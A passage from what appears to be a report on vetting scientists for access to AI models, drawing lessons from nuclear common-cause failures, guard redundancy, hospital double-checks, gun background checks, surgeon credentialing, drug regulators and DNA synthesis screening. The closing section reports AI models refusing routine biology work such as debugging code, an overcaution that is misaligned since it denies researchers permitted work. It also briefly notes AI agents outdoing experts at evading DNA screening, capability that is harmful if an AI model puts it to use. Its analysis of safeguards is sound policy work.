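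The inputs also differ, because Knight and Leveson generated theirs at random, while a dishonest applicant picks his own case. The programs failed together on only about one in 800 of the random inputs. But all 323 inputs that defeated the Virginia program also defeated its Irvine counterpart, so anyone who had found one of them could have used it against both.

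## Studies of layered safeguards and human double-checking

Nuclear reactors are built with defence in depth. They have two or more pumps where one would do, and generators in case the power fails. To estimate the chance of an accident, engineers have to know how often a single cause will stop all the pumps. They cannot run a million test cases, so they learn how often safeguards fail together by recording what goes wrong at working reactors.

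### Shared failures at American reactors

The NRC gets its figures from a database that Idaho National Laboratory maintains. Analysts read the failure reports that plants file and look for cases where at least two components of one system at one plant failed or deteriorated at nearly the same time from a single cause. Many cases are ambiguous, so the analysts score them in fractions. If three components were damaged but might still have worked, the event could count as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double failure and 0.01 of a triple failure.

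Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) give the results for 2006 to 2020 in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*. The last column of the table shows the beta factor for a pair of similar components, which is the share of failures that affect both.

| Type of failure | Separate failures | Shared failures | Estimated share that hit both of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures to start, open or close on demand | 2,189 | 43 | 1.3% |
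| All failures while operating | 2,105 | 55 | 2.2% |
| Motor-driven pumps that do not start | 340 | 4 | 1.1% |
| Emergency diesel generators that do not start | 153 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Water-intake screens clogged in extreme conditions | 18 | 8 | 15% |

The estimated shares also draw on earlier data and give partial failures less weight, so they don't equal one count divided by the other. All except the share for clogged screens are well below the 0.07 to 0.4 range that Littlewood cited for machinery.

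The more reliable components or checkers are, the more a small beta factor matters. Suppose each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, both would fail about once in a million. A beta factor of 1.3% adds about 13 joint failures per million, so the pair fails roughly 14 times as often. For checkers with error rates of 5%, like the providers in the earlier examples, the same beta factor would only raise the rate at which both are wrong from 0.25% to 0.31%.

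But 1.3% is probably much too low for vetting. The analysts leave out failures that start in other equipment. If two pumps stop because they share a power supply, engineers model the supply separately and don't count the event as a common-cause failure of the pumps. A vendor that checks passports for two AI providers is more like the power supply. Unlike pumps, vetting also has to deal with people trying to find its weak points. The AI judges described earlier are closer to vetting in that they had to make judgements, and they repeated roughly 60% of each other's mistakes.

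There is also a reason to expect less dependence between providers. The database covers equipment within one reactor unit, whereas two companies are more like neighbouring reactors. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a belief that equipment in different units is usually less closely linked. As of July 2026, the laboratory was still planning a study to measure this.

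About 1.1% of pump failures to start affect both pumps in a pair, but the share varies by cause: 1.5% for errors in design or manufacture, 1.9% for human errors such as poor maintenance, and 3.5% for environmental causes such as debris or abnormal temperatures. Failures from wear inside a component are less likely than average to be shared. A tired reviewer is a bit like a worn part, while a new kind of forgery that many applicants copy is more like debris in the water, because it reaches every provider at about the same time.

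Recorded shared failures at reactors fell from about 33 a year between 1997 and 2001 to about three a year between 2017 and 2020. More varied equipment is only one of several defences against them. Ma and Kvarfordt list it fourth and better maintenance first. Ma and colleagues expect future estimates to be harder to make because shared failures are now so scarce.

### Why more guards might mean less security

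Unlike pumps, people might work less hard when someone else is doing the same job. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004), a political scientist at Stanford, gave three reasons why this could backfire.

Extra components can introduce a fault that disables the whole system. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) explains this with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A second engine helps if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and bring down the aircraft. The equivalent among guards is an insider who works for the attackers. If each guard has a chance q of being an insider, the chance of at least one insider among n guards is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The same formula gives Keller's chance of approval by at least one of n providers. If q is 1%, the chance of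 at least one insider is about 10% for ten guards and 39% for fifty.

Sagan's second reason is shirking, when people make less effort because they expect others to do the job. The third is overcompensation, when people take bigger risks because they feel better protected. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) applies shirking to people who check each other's work. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the cause. As an example of overcompensation, he describes operators who go past a machine's first safety limit because they trust the second to stop them.

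Individual cases are the best evidence for the argument about insiders. In *Insider Threats* (2017), a recorded discussion from the Stanford Center for International Security and Cooperation, Sagan recalled the 1984 assassination of India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi. After death threats, her security staff arranged for more guards. One of the new guards conspired with an existing one, Beant Singh, to be on duty at the same time, and they shot her. The case shows that a trusted guard can be the attacker. It is weaker evidence that adding guards increases the risk, since Singh might have killed her alone.

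The evidence for shirking is less direct. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people are less likely to respond to an emergency when others are present, but a witness in the street, unlike a guard or a reviewer, has no assigned duty. The Genesis crash does not settle the matter either, since a hundred reviewers might miss a switch because each relied on the others or because they all worked from a misleading drawing. These two causes can look the same from outside, but they need different remedies.

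### How strong the effects would have to be

To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that a single guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that no public data show how strong such effects are, and that a small change in the assumption greatly changes the result. Bunn multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added, rather than subtracting 15 points, and then tried 0.95.

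If each of n guards has effectiveness e, and one success is enough to stop an attack, the force's effectiveness is 1 − (1 − e)^n. The table applies this formula to the three assumptions.

| Number of guards | Subtract 15 points per extra guard | Multiply by 0.85 per extra guard | Multiply by 0.95 per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
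| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | Nearly 100% |

Under Sagan's assumption, six guards are useless. Bunn considers multiplication more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think that each guard has stopped working. That is reasonable, but the popularity of large forces is only weak evidence that they work. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* notes that leaders also have a political motive for adding guards, to show that they are doing something.

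Bunn also describes how adding guards can either weaken or strengthen security. Expanding a guard force too quickly can lead to tired guards, thinner background checks and lower pay, and interviews suggested that all of these had happened at some American plants after 2001. But guards at some plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to lose, so a larger force might make each of them braver. A larger force can also apply a two-person rule, under which nobody performs a critical task alone, and one traitor matters much less among 20 guards than among five.

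A two-person rule for vetting would require two reviewers to approve each applicant, so someone who bribed one would still have to get past the other. Separate providers don't give this protection when approval from one is enough.

Other replies disputed the framing. Ghaffarzadegan reports that Apostolakis doubted that an extra guard is really a redundant component, since one guard may not be able to do the whole job, and that Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, was more concerned that redundancy makes people feel safe.

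Ghaffarzadegan then built a computer simulation of a country that hires guards whenever its people feel insecure. Insiders made this policy backfire. As the force grew, supervision weakened, more infiltrators got in, and security fell, so the authorities hired still more guards. Shirking wasted money and made the insider problem worse. Overcompensation didn't cause a failure by itself, but it made the system more vulnerable to insiders. These results show that Sagan's account is coherent, but they depend on the assumption that supervisory capacity stays fixed as the number of guards grows. A country that hired supervisors along with guards might not see the same spiral.

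Bunn suggested getting real data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already hold with equipment similar to laser tag. Researchers could compare the results for guard forces of different sizes. But the guards know when a test is taking place, which is when they are least likely to shirk. Sagan said in 2017 that the exchange with Bunn had been "more theoretical" and had made both of them realise how little good empirical work there was on insiders.

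### Double-checking medicines

Evidence from hospitals is closer to vetting, because staff there routinely repeat each other's checks. Before a patient receives a risky drug, a second person may confirm the drug, the dose and the patient's name. The check is independent only if the second person reaches an answer without knowing the first person's. A nurse who holds up a syringe and says "five millilitres, yes?" is asking her colleague to agree. If the colleague instead works out the dose from the prescription and then compares, she has a fair chance of catching an arithmetic mistake.

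Recommendations for double-checking are common. *Understanding Medication Errors in Intensive Care Settings and Operating Rooms*, a systematic review, found two articles on intensive care which state that staff must double-check intravenous medicines. However, *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites another systematic review, which compared double-checking with single-checking and found insufficient evidence that a second check lowers the rate of errors in giving medicines. Most of the comparative studies had not defined an independent check or had not examined whether staff carried one out, so it is unclear from them whether independent checks fail to help or staff seldom make them.

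The antimicrobial study itself was more favourable. Staff double-checked 260 prescriptions, 11 of which had missed doses, and the study estimated that double-checking reduced the risk of a missed dose by 30%. A missed dose is fairly easy for a second person to notice because it leaves a gap in the record. A wrong dose that the first person has confidently written down is harder to spot, as is a false job title on a genuine letterhead.

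One problem is that people who are supposed to double-check often do very little checking. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes an exercise in which hospital staff prepared and gave an opioid in a room full of planted errors. They spotted or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards, but performed a median of only one of the seven double-check steps. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% carried out any of the other steps. An audit that recorded only whether a second person was involved would have missed most of these omissions.

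The same exercise gives some support for using different kinds of reviewer. Nurses and healthcare assistants were more careful about expiry dates and choosing the right syringe, while doctors more often noticed a documented allergy. A biosafety officer and a fraud investigator might likewise find different problems in Keller's application. However, the professions did equally badly at the double-check itself, so mixing professions would not have made up for the skipped steps.

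Double-checking everything may even be worse than double-checking selectively. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian hospitals, found that double-checking during preparation was better at detecting errors when staff limited it to high-alert drugs, those most likely to cause serious harm. One explanation is that staff check mechanically when they have to double-check every drug. But the units chose their own policies, so those that checked selectively may have differed in other ways. If this explanation is right, AI providers should reserve second reviews for the riskiest access and do them carefully.

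Researchers can find out what checkers do by watching them. In 2016, trained observers followed nurses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital as they prepared and gave medicines. The observers had first practised until their records agreed closely. *Are Paediatric Nurses at Risk of Harm From Dosage Form Manipulation Practices* used these observations to study a different problem, the handling of hazardous drugs. An observer in an AI company's vetting team could similarly note whether the second reviewer opened the documents before seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

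### Would a second provider look less closely?

Suppose company A has approved Keller, and he mentions this when he applies to company B. He has good reason to, and he could also forge a forwarded approval email. B's reviewer might then skip the telephone call. The research on bystanders and the skipped steps in the hospital exercise make this plausible, but neither involved AI providers, so it remains a hypothesis for vetting.

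B could reasonably rely on A's decision if A had learned something that B had not. If A approves 90% of honest applicants and 5% of dangerous ones, its approval makes the odds that an applicant is honest 18 times as high. But if both companies have the same letter and A only read it, B learns very little from the approval that it couldn't learn from the letter. A reviewer who sees only the word "approved" cannot tell which situation applies.

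The damage would also depend on which applicants the reviewer checked less carefully. Suppose A and B each normally wrongly approve 5% of dangerous applicants, but B wrongly approves 30% of those A has already approved. The chance that a dangerous applicant gets access to at least one model stays at 9.75%, because B's lapse affects only people who already have access to A's model. The chance that he gets access to both rises from 0.25% to 1.5%. If harm required both models, the risk would be six times as high, though still lower than if A's check were the only one.

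It would be worse if every provider relaxed its checks before any had decided, because each assumed the others would be careful. With four providers and independent errors, Keller's chance of getting in somewhere would rise from 18.5% to 26.8% if each provider's error rate rose from 5% to 7.5%. But if two providers both had to approve him, each could let its error rate rise to about 22% before the pair did worse than one provider with a 5% error rate. Sagan's warning about shirking is therefore more serious for separate approvals than for successive checks, unless the two reviewers also share their mistakes.

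Providers could test the hypothesis fairly cheaply. They could give reviewers invented applications with forged letters, tell half of the reviewers that another company had approved the applicant, and compare the results. If wrongful approvals rose from 5% to 10%, about 870 reviews would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A drop in telephone calls would probably show up sooner. The reviewers shouldn't know which applications are part of the test, or they will check those more carefully than usual.

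### Layers that do different jobs

Defence in depth usually means combining different safeguards, which should be harder to defeat together than two versions of one check. But different safeguards can still all fail, as they did before the 2009 shooting at the Fort Hood army base in Texas, where an army psychiatrist named Nidal Hasan killed 13 people. At the Stanford Center for International Security and Cooperation discussion, the political scientist Amy Zegart described three systems that could have stopped him, each of which failed for its own reasons. The army was short of psychiatrists, so his superiors had little incentive to discipline him. The promotion forms had almost no room for warning signs. An investigator on an FBI-led task force, whose background was in fraud and waste, spent four hours on the case and decided that Hasan's emails to a terrorist leader were legitimate research.

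Colleagues had called Hasan a ticking time bomb, so the danger he posed was not well hidden. The three systems had different purposes and faults, yet all of them missed him. One disaster cannot show how often this happens, because nobody investigates the cases in which the second system worked. It does show that giving each layer a separate job does not guarantee independence.

Screening can make people less alert afterwards. Bunn and Sagan's later collection of cases, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, describes organisations that see their staff as a carefully screened elite and assume that traitors are somebody else's problem. A provider could make the same mistake by reading an approved scientist's odd request charitably because the scientist had passed vetting. Monitoring would then repeat the vetting error instead of correcting it.

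Recent biosecurity papers recommend defence in depth more often than they measure it. *Know Your Scientist*, described earlier, states that each of its tiers has independent security value. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, also argue for layers, and they cite good evidence that single safeguards can fail. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers partly undid this by training it further on 110 such viruses. Because this evidence covers only one safeguard, it cannot show how often two fail together.

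One reason to expect joint failures, which Chan and colleagues identify, is that insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of dangerous people. If their failures were independent, one in 1,000 would get past all three. But if 2% of dangerous people were insiders who defeat every layer, and each layer still missed 10% overall, about 20 in 1,000 would get through.

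Expertise also links the layers. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which AI models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Lack of practical skill is therefore still a barrier for many would-be attackers. But an applicant who can convince a careful reviewer that they are a virologist is more likely than most to have that skill, so this barrier is less likely to stop the people who get past vetting.

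A failure in vetting could weaken a later layer. Companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, often by comparing them with known ones. In one set of tests that Chan and colleagues cite, every AI agent did better than the median human expert at tasks that included evading such screening. Keller's lie about his job would not fool a DNA company's software, but the model he obtained by lying might help him evade it, if the model's remaining safeguards allowed such requests. The DNA company's protection would then depend partly on how carefully the AI provider had checked him.

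## Records from fields where several bodies check the same person or product

Gun dealers, hospitals, drug regulators and companies that make DNA to order have for years made separate decisions about the same buyers, doctors and products. Some of their mistakes led to inquiries or trials, which traced who knew what and when.

### Four gun sales and one missing record

On 5 November 2017, a former member of the US Air Force killed 26 people and wounded 22 others at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. Five years earlier, a court-martial had convicted him of assaulting his wife and stepson. That conviction should have stopped any licensed dealer from selling him a gun, but he later bought four guns from three shops in Colorado and Texas, and used three of the guns in the attack.

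Before a gun sale, a licensed dealer sends the buyer's details to the National Instant Criminal Background Check System, which the FBI runs. The Defense Department Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation into the United States Air Force's Failure to Submit* (2018) reconstructs the gunman's purchases. At all four sales, the dealer requested the check, a search of three databases found nothing against the gunman, and the sale went ahead. The Air Force had never sent the FBI his fingerprints or the result of his trial.

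The shops had almost no information of their own to add. At each sale the gunman signed a form falsely stating that he had never been convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. The dealer kept the form and sent the FBI only his identifying details, so nobody compared his answer with another source. The fourth check could not draw on the first three because the FBI destroys nearly all its records of an approved sale within 24 hours.

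Several people in the Air Force were responsible for making sure the record reached the FBI. Two units investigated him, and both should have sent his fingerprints. Between them they missed four chances to send the fingerprints and two to send the trial result. Supervisors at one unit reviewed the case 15 times in 17 months, but they looked at entries in a computer system while the unsent fingerprint cards were in the case file. When that unit closed the case, its head certified that the fingerprints had gone to the FBI. He told the inspectors he had assumed the agent on the case had sent them.

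This resembles the shirking that Sagan described among guards, although nobody here seems to have chosen to do less; they assumed an earlier step had been done. The two units also had separate staff, who understood the rules equally poorly. Three investigators in one unit gave the inspectors three different accounts of when to submit fingerprints, all wrong. As with Knight and Leveson's programs, different mistakes led to the same failure. A navy prison did keep the gunman's fingerprints, but navy rules barred its staff from sending them to the FBI.

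One notorious case cannot show how often such records go missing. The inspectors' audit of 2,502 convicted service members in 2015 and 2016 is better evidence. The armed forces had failed to send fingerprint cards for 24% of them and trial results for 31%. Suppose, for comparison, that four dealers each relied on a separately kept record, and that each record was missing for 24% of offenders. If the omissions were independent, all four records would be missing for only 0.33%. With one database, a missing record is missing at every shop, so the figure stays at 24% however many shops there are. (Not all of these offenders could have bought a gun, since some may have had other records that barred them.)

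Individual units varied widely around the average. The Air Force's main criminal investigators had failed to send 2% of their fingerprint cards, and its security forces 60%. A dealer could not know which unit had handled a buyer's case, or whether an empty search result meant a clean past. AI providers that relied on universities' background checks would be in a similar position. Their protection against an invented doctorate would depend more on which university employed the applicant than on how many providers he applied to.

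After the shooting, the Air Force reviewed old case files, retrained its agents and set up a central team to handle criminal records. Improving the record was the right remedy because a check by a fifth dealer would have added nothing. The need for this was already known. In a later evaluation, the DoD Office of Inspector General noted that its previous reviews had repeatedly found similar deficiencies.

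### A surgeon who moved between hospitals

Each American hospital decides for itself whether to grant a doctor clinical privileges, which are permission to treat patients there. Congress created the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), which opened in 1990, to stop doctors who had lost privileges at one hospital from quietly starting again at another. A hospital must file a report if it restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days because of poor care or misconduct, or if the doctor gives them up while under investigation. It must also search the data bank whenever a doctor applies for privileges and every two years afterwards, according to NPDB's *Hospitals*. In early 2013, NPDB's *Health Care Organizations* applied the same rule to temporary privileges.

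Hospitals therefore have a shared record, as gun dealers do, but they also make their own inquiries by writing to referees and asking previous hospitals for their files. A careful hospital could learn something that was not in the data bank.

ProPublica's *Dr. Death* describes how the neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch got past these checks. He operated on 37 patients in the Dallas area in roughly two years. Of these, 33 were injured during or after surgery and two died in hospital. In 2017 a jury convicted him of injuring an elderly patient, and he received a life sentence.

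Unlike Keller, Duntsch was who he said he was. His degrees were also genuine, so an identity check would have cleared him. A surgeon who tried to repair one of his operations found the damage so strange that he suspected an impostor and, according to the Dallas television station WFAA, faxed a photograph of Duntsch to the university where he had trained. Duntsch's CV did not show how few operations he had done in training. Prosecutors later counted fewer than 100, compared with about 1,000 for a typical neurosurgeon. His referees had praised him highly, and one of them was an old family friend who had invested in his company.

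At his first hospital, Baylor Regional Medical Center at Plano, one patient was left unable to move from the neck down and another bled to death. The hospital's review found that his work fell below the standard of care. He resigned in April 2012, two days after the review ended. Because his departure was technically voluntary and his leave had lasted less than 31 days, Baylor did not have to report him to the data bank. It also gave him a letter saying that it had never restricted or suspended his privileges.

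Dallas Medical Center gave him temporary privileges that June without waiting for his file from Baylor. A search of the data bank would have found no report from Baylor. He performed three operations there in about a week. One of the patients died and another never regained her mobility. The hospital withdrew his privileges but didn't report him, because its lawyers wrongly believed that the rules treated temporary privileges differently.

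Methodist Hospital in McKinney refused him privileges in about the middle of 2012, citing "substandard or inadequate care" at Baylor. Evidently a hospital could find out about Baylor even while the data bank had no report. Dallas Medical Center was assessing him at about the same time, and Methodist probably reached a different decision because it had found out more.

Methodist's refusal protected only its own patients. Its report to the data bank is dated January 2013, about six months after the refusal, and by then Duntsch had operated at a surgery centre in the suburb of Frisco. Even after the report, University General Hospital in Dallas took him on that spring. According to WFAA, other people had warned both the surgery centre and University General about his history, but both let him operate.

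ProPublica suggests that money can explain those last two decisions, which a missing record cannot, since an average neurosurgeon brings a hospital $2.4 million a year in revenue. An AI provider may likewise be tempted to disregard a warning about a large customer, so warnings between checkers are useful only if the recipient has a reason to act on them.

Two surgeons who had seen Duntsch's results, Randall Kirby and Robert Henderson, did more to stop him than most of the hospitals that employed him. They called hospitals and complained to the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors in the state. The board suspended his licence in June 2013, about ten months after it began investigating. No hospital in the state can overrule a suspension, so it is a binding refusal, with the drawbacks for honest people shown in the earlier arithmetic. The board's head at the time said that complications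 are common in neurosurgery and that a hasty suspension would have been unfair. Such caution protects competent surgeons from wrongful refusal, but it also gave Duntsch time to injure more patients.

Duntsch's case was extreme, but many hospitals file no reports with the data bank. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that about 75% of hospitals reported no adverse actions between September 1990 and the end of 1993. The consumer group Public Citizen found that almost 50% had never filed a report by the end of 2007, and *3 loopholes incentivize hospitals to not report physician safety concerns*, in Becker's Hospital Review, put the share at roughly 45% after 33 years. WFAA found that two in three Texas hospitals had never filed one.

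A single report in 33 years takes a hospital off the list, so the share of hospitals on it would fall over time even if reporting never improved. Some small hospitals may have had nobody to report. But before the data bank opened, the government had expected 5,000 reports a year and the health care industry had expected 10,000, and far fewer arrived. The problem also persists in public hospitals. The GAO, the federal audit office, found that five veterans' facilities had not started the process of deciding whether to report seven health workers.

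One body's report does not always lead another to act. Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards Fail to Discipline Doctors With Hospital Actions Against Them* counted 5,887 doctors whom a hospital or similar body had disciplined but no state board ever had. Some may have stopped practising, and in other cases a board may have had good reason to disagree with the hospital, but the number is still large.

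AI providers could easily recreate Baylor's loophole. If they agreed to tell each other whenever they refused an applicant, a provider that suspected Keller's letter but feared a lawsuit could invite him to withdraw his application, so there would be no refusal to report.

### Thalidomide and the agreement between drug regulators

Separate checking had one famous success with thalidomide, a sedative. When an American company applied to sell it in September 1960, the drug was already on sale in West Germany, and it later reached dozens of countries. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the evidence of safety was too weak and kept asking for more. She grew more worried after reading a report of nerve damage in British patients. She was still withholding approval in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects.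 Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but only a small number in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors for trials.

Kelsey demanded more proof than others had. She did not foresee the birth defects, but the delay gave evidence of them time to arrive from other countries. A cautious AI provider could benefit in the same way by waiting to see how an applicant behaved elsewhere, but only if the first provider noticed misuse and passed the information on. Doctors published what they found about thalidomide in medical journals, whereas AI companies do not routinely publish what they learn about individual customers.

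When thalidomide was first sold, some countries, including Britain, did not require a regulator to approve a new drug's safety before it went on sale. Those countries had no second check that could fail, so the case should not be counted as one regulator's success against dozens of regulators' failures.

Kelsey's refusal worked mainly because it covered a whole market. The company could not lawfully sell the drug to American patients on the basis of a German decision. A refusal by one AI provider covers only that provider, so the person refused can still seek access from the others.

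Modern regulators rarely disagree so sharply. Officials from the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) compared their decisions on 107 applications for new medicines between 2014 and 2016. According to Paquet, the agencies' first decisions agreed 91% of the time, rising to 98% after companies resubmitted applications or asked for a re-examination. Brennan (2019), in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*, names the two drugs on which they finally differed: corifollitropin alfa (a fertility treatment) and ataluren (for a muscle-wasting disease). Both were approved only in Europe.

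Two agencies that each approved 95% of applications at random would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), so agreement of 91% is not evidence that the second agency adds little. Most applications are likely to pass anywhere, because companies seldom spend years on an application they expect to fail. Similarly, if nearly all applicants for AI vetting were honest, two providers could agree on more than 90% of them even if neither could recognise a forged letter. The officials counted all decisions, whether right or wrong. To learn whether one agency catches the other's mistakes, researchers would have to start from drugs that turned out to be harmful or useless and count how many both had approved.

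According to the EMA, it and the FDA disagreed most often because they reached different conclusions about whether a drug worked, and next most often because they had received different clinical data. Companies often applied to the FDA first, so the EMA sometimes saw additional trials or longer follow-up of the same patients. Brennan quotes the officials as finding a "remarkable similarity" in the scientific issues the two agencies raised. When the FDA approved a drug on the second attempt, it had usually just received data that the EMA already had during its first review. Much of the disagreement therefore arose because the agencies saw the evidence at different times.

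But experts can also read the same evidence differently. Brennan describes a sickle cell drug, glutamine, that the FDA approved because patients taking it in a trial made fewer hospital visits for painful crises than those on a placebo. The EMA's committee concluded that the main study had not shown this. In *FDA first to global follow-on*, a study of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved by faster routes, 19 of 28 later European approvals rested on the same main trials as the American ones but differed in at least one part of the analysis. *New drug submissions in Canada and a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration and the EMA* identified five drugs for which Canada and Europe had considered the same information. For two of them, the company withdrew its application in Canada, but Europe approved the drug.

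These disagreements show that two checkers can reach different decisions from the same file, but not which checker was right. Drug reviewers also have far more material to disagree about than someone reviewing a two-page letter, who may have nothing to reanalyse.

The agencies also run joint working groups, share information and sometimes advise companies in parallel. The EMA says that both evaluate applications independently, but suggests that this cooperation may have helped to align their decisions. If so, the agencies may be correcting each other's mistakes or adopting each other's assumptions, either of which would raise the agreement rate.

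Comparing only whether each agency approved a drug can also hide why the outcomes differ. *To what degree are review outcomes aligned for new active substances* (Kühler, Bujar and colleagues, 2019) looked at 115 new drugs that the FDA, the EMA or both had approved from 2014 to 2016. Both had approved 82, only the FDA had approved 24, and only the EMA had approved nine. The share approved by only one agency is far higher than the rate of disagreement the officials found, but none of these 33 differences came from a rejection by the other agency. Most often the company had not applied there, or the other agency's decision fell outside the period or scope of the study.

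Anyone comparing AI providers could make the same mistake by assuming that a scientist with access to one company's model was refused by the other. Kühler and colleagues also found that, among 52 drugs submitted to both agencies within about three months, the EMA changed the proposed use of 21. The FDA did so for 17 of the 46 drugs the researchers could check. Two approvals of the same drug may therefore permit different uses, just as AI providers' access tiers permit different things.

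### DNA companies that each screen their orders

Laboratories can order DNA of a specified sequence from many companies, and they choose among them by price, speed and the length of DNA each can make. The trade grew up as an ordinary branch of laboratory supply, without a central body to license customers, and screening has been largely voluntary for most of its history. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to a common procedure for checking both the sequence and the customer, but each company still decides for itself whether to fill an order.

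Customers also have good reasons to keep their orders private, since a sequence can reveal unpublished research or a trade secret. Companies therefore do not routinely tell each other what a laboratory has bought or tried to buy. A laboratory that one company refuses can try another, which may not know about the refusal.

In published tests covering many companies, most supplied DNA that adequate screening should have stopped.

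That result is worrying for two reasons. First, a buyer needs only one company to accept an order, so the laxest company sets the minimum risk for the market, as with AI providers. Second, when most companies make the same mistake, a buyer doesn't need to search for the laxest one. Companies that follow a common procedure and compare orders with similar lists of dangerous sequences could easily have the same gaps. A common procedure may still be an improvement, since it can bring careless companies up to a minimum standard.

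Honest customers benefit from having several companies to choose from. If one company's software mistakes a harmless gene for part of a dangerous one, the laboratory can order from another company and lose only a few days.

### Catches that nobody hears about

The Sutherland Springs shooting and Duntsch's operations can show how separate checkers come to fail together, but not how often they do. Both are well documented because people died. Nobody holds an inquiry when a background check stops a sale, and the FBI's system stops many thousands every year. If every hospital in Dallas had turned Duntsch down, he would have harmed nobody there, and no reporter would have investigated him.

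Even when a checker in these records caught a problem, we know about it only because somebody else failed. A lawyer for one of Duntsch's patients obtained Methodist's report to the data bank, and few people outside the hospital would otherwise have known of its refusal. Kelsey became famous because other countries had sold thalidomide. If they had all refused it, her caution might have looked like needless delay. So besides being biased against separate checking, the records overrepresent dramatic cases in which one careful checker disagreed with several careless ones, and underrepresent ordinary cases in which all of them were right.

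Counts that include every case in a period are less vulnerable to this bias. The audit of military records and the comparison of 107 drug applications are both counts of this kind, though the audit measures gaps in a shared record and the comparison measures agreement. Neither measures how many of one checker's wrongful admissions a second checker would have stopped, which is what AI providers would most like to know.

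### How closely each field resembles AI access

| Field | What the checkers share | What they do separately | Did a separate checker catch the error? | Is one approval enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun sales | The FBI's databases | Very little | No | Yes |
| Hospital appointments | The data bank, referees, previous hospitals' files | Inquiries and decisions | One hospital did, but others appointed him | Yes, to operate at that hospital |
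| Drug approval | Much of the clinical data | Analysis and decisions | Yes, in the case of thalidomide | Only in that regulator's territory |
| Gene synthesis | Similar lists of dangerous sequences, often a common procedure | Decisions and customer checks | Seldom, in published tests | Yes |

Gene synthesis is the closest match to AI access. Competing companies sell similar products with both peaceful and dangerous uses, and a customer needs only one seller. The main difference is that a DNA company sees the exact sequence before it ships anything, so it can stop a dangerous order even from a customer everyone trusts. An AI provider that vets researchers approves a person without knowing what they will later request. The classifiers and monitoring that remain after approval are closer to a DNA company's sequence check.

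Gun sales resemble AI access only to the extent that AI providers rely on the same records as one another. A gun shop has little to go on beyond the buyer's form and the database, but an AI provider can also phone an applicant's department or read their publications. The Sutherland Springs sales are therefore a worst case for AI providers, and how close providers come to it depends on how many of these extra checks they make.

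Drug approval is the least similar to researcher checks at AI providers, because each regulator controls access to its own market. The comparison would be closer if an applicant needed approval from every provider, or if only one provider's model could do what the applicant wanted.

Hospital appointments resemble AI providers' researcher checks more closely than drug approval does. The applicants are professionals with real qualifications, institutions vouch for them, and the organisations that check them also profit from admitting them. But a surgeon's mistakes are hard to hide from other surgeons. Kirby and Henderson recognised Duntsch's mistakes because they had to repair the damage, and neither needed a hospital's permission to report him. When a scientist misuses an AI model, the company that approved him may be the only one able to notice before anyone gets hurt.

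## What duplicated review costs and what could be shared

When a scientist applies to a second AI provider, the provider pays reviewers and perhaps a vendor to check her, while she fills in another form and waits. Her institution has to find someone with the authority to sign. OpenAI's biology terms also require the institution to name a person to watch for insider threats and to accept some legal liability. If the wait delays work on a vaccine, patients are harmed too, though nobody's accounts include that harm.

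Adding a second provider duplicates the forms, the contracts and the reviewers' reading, but one insider-threat officer can oversee access to both companies' models, and the personnel office doesn't have to repeat its background checks.

### Blocked requests and barriers to vetting

Biologists who use AI mostly complain about blocked requests. In July 2026, csernab posted *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* on OpenAI's user forum, reporting that ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex often refused even to debug code or summarise results. In another thread, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a researcher with an August deadline had counted on Codex to work overnight, but it stopped with a warning about biological research. A virologist in Taiwan could not get an answer about whether the acidity inside cells changes during an enterovirus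 infection.

Anthropic's customers had similar trouble. *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some sessions stopped mid-task before the August update that cut biology blocks by about 85%. Anthropic still sends research questions to its Opus models, so a researcher who triggers the safeguard usually gets a weaker answer instead of none. She probably loses less than she would from a refusal, but the loss is harder to measure because she may never learn what the better model would have told her.

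Forum posts can't show how common these problems are, since people seldom post about an ordinary day's work. But they help separate the problems caused by blocks from those caused by vetting. A better classifier would have allowed the question about acidity without anyone checking who had asked it. But the same virologist also could not apply for OpenAI's Trusted Access, because the university had no institutional account and no budget for one. An immunology student in the United States had already given OpenAI proof of identity and still could not apply as an individual.

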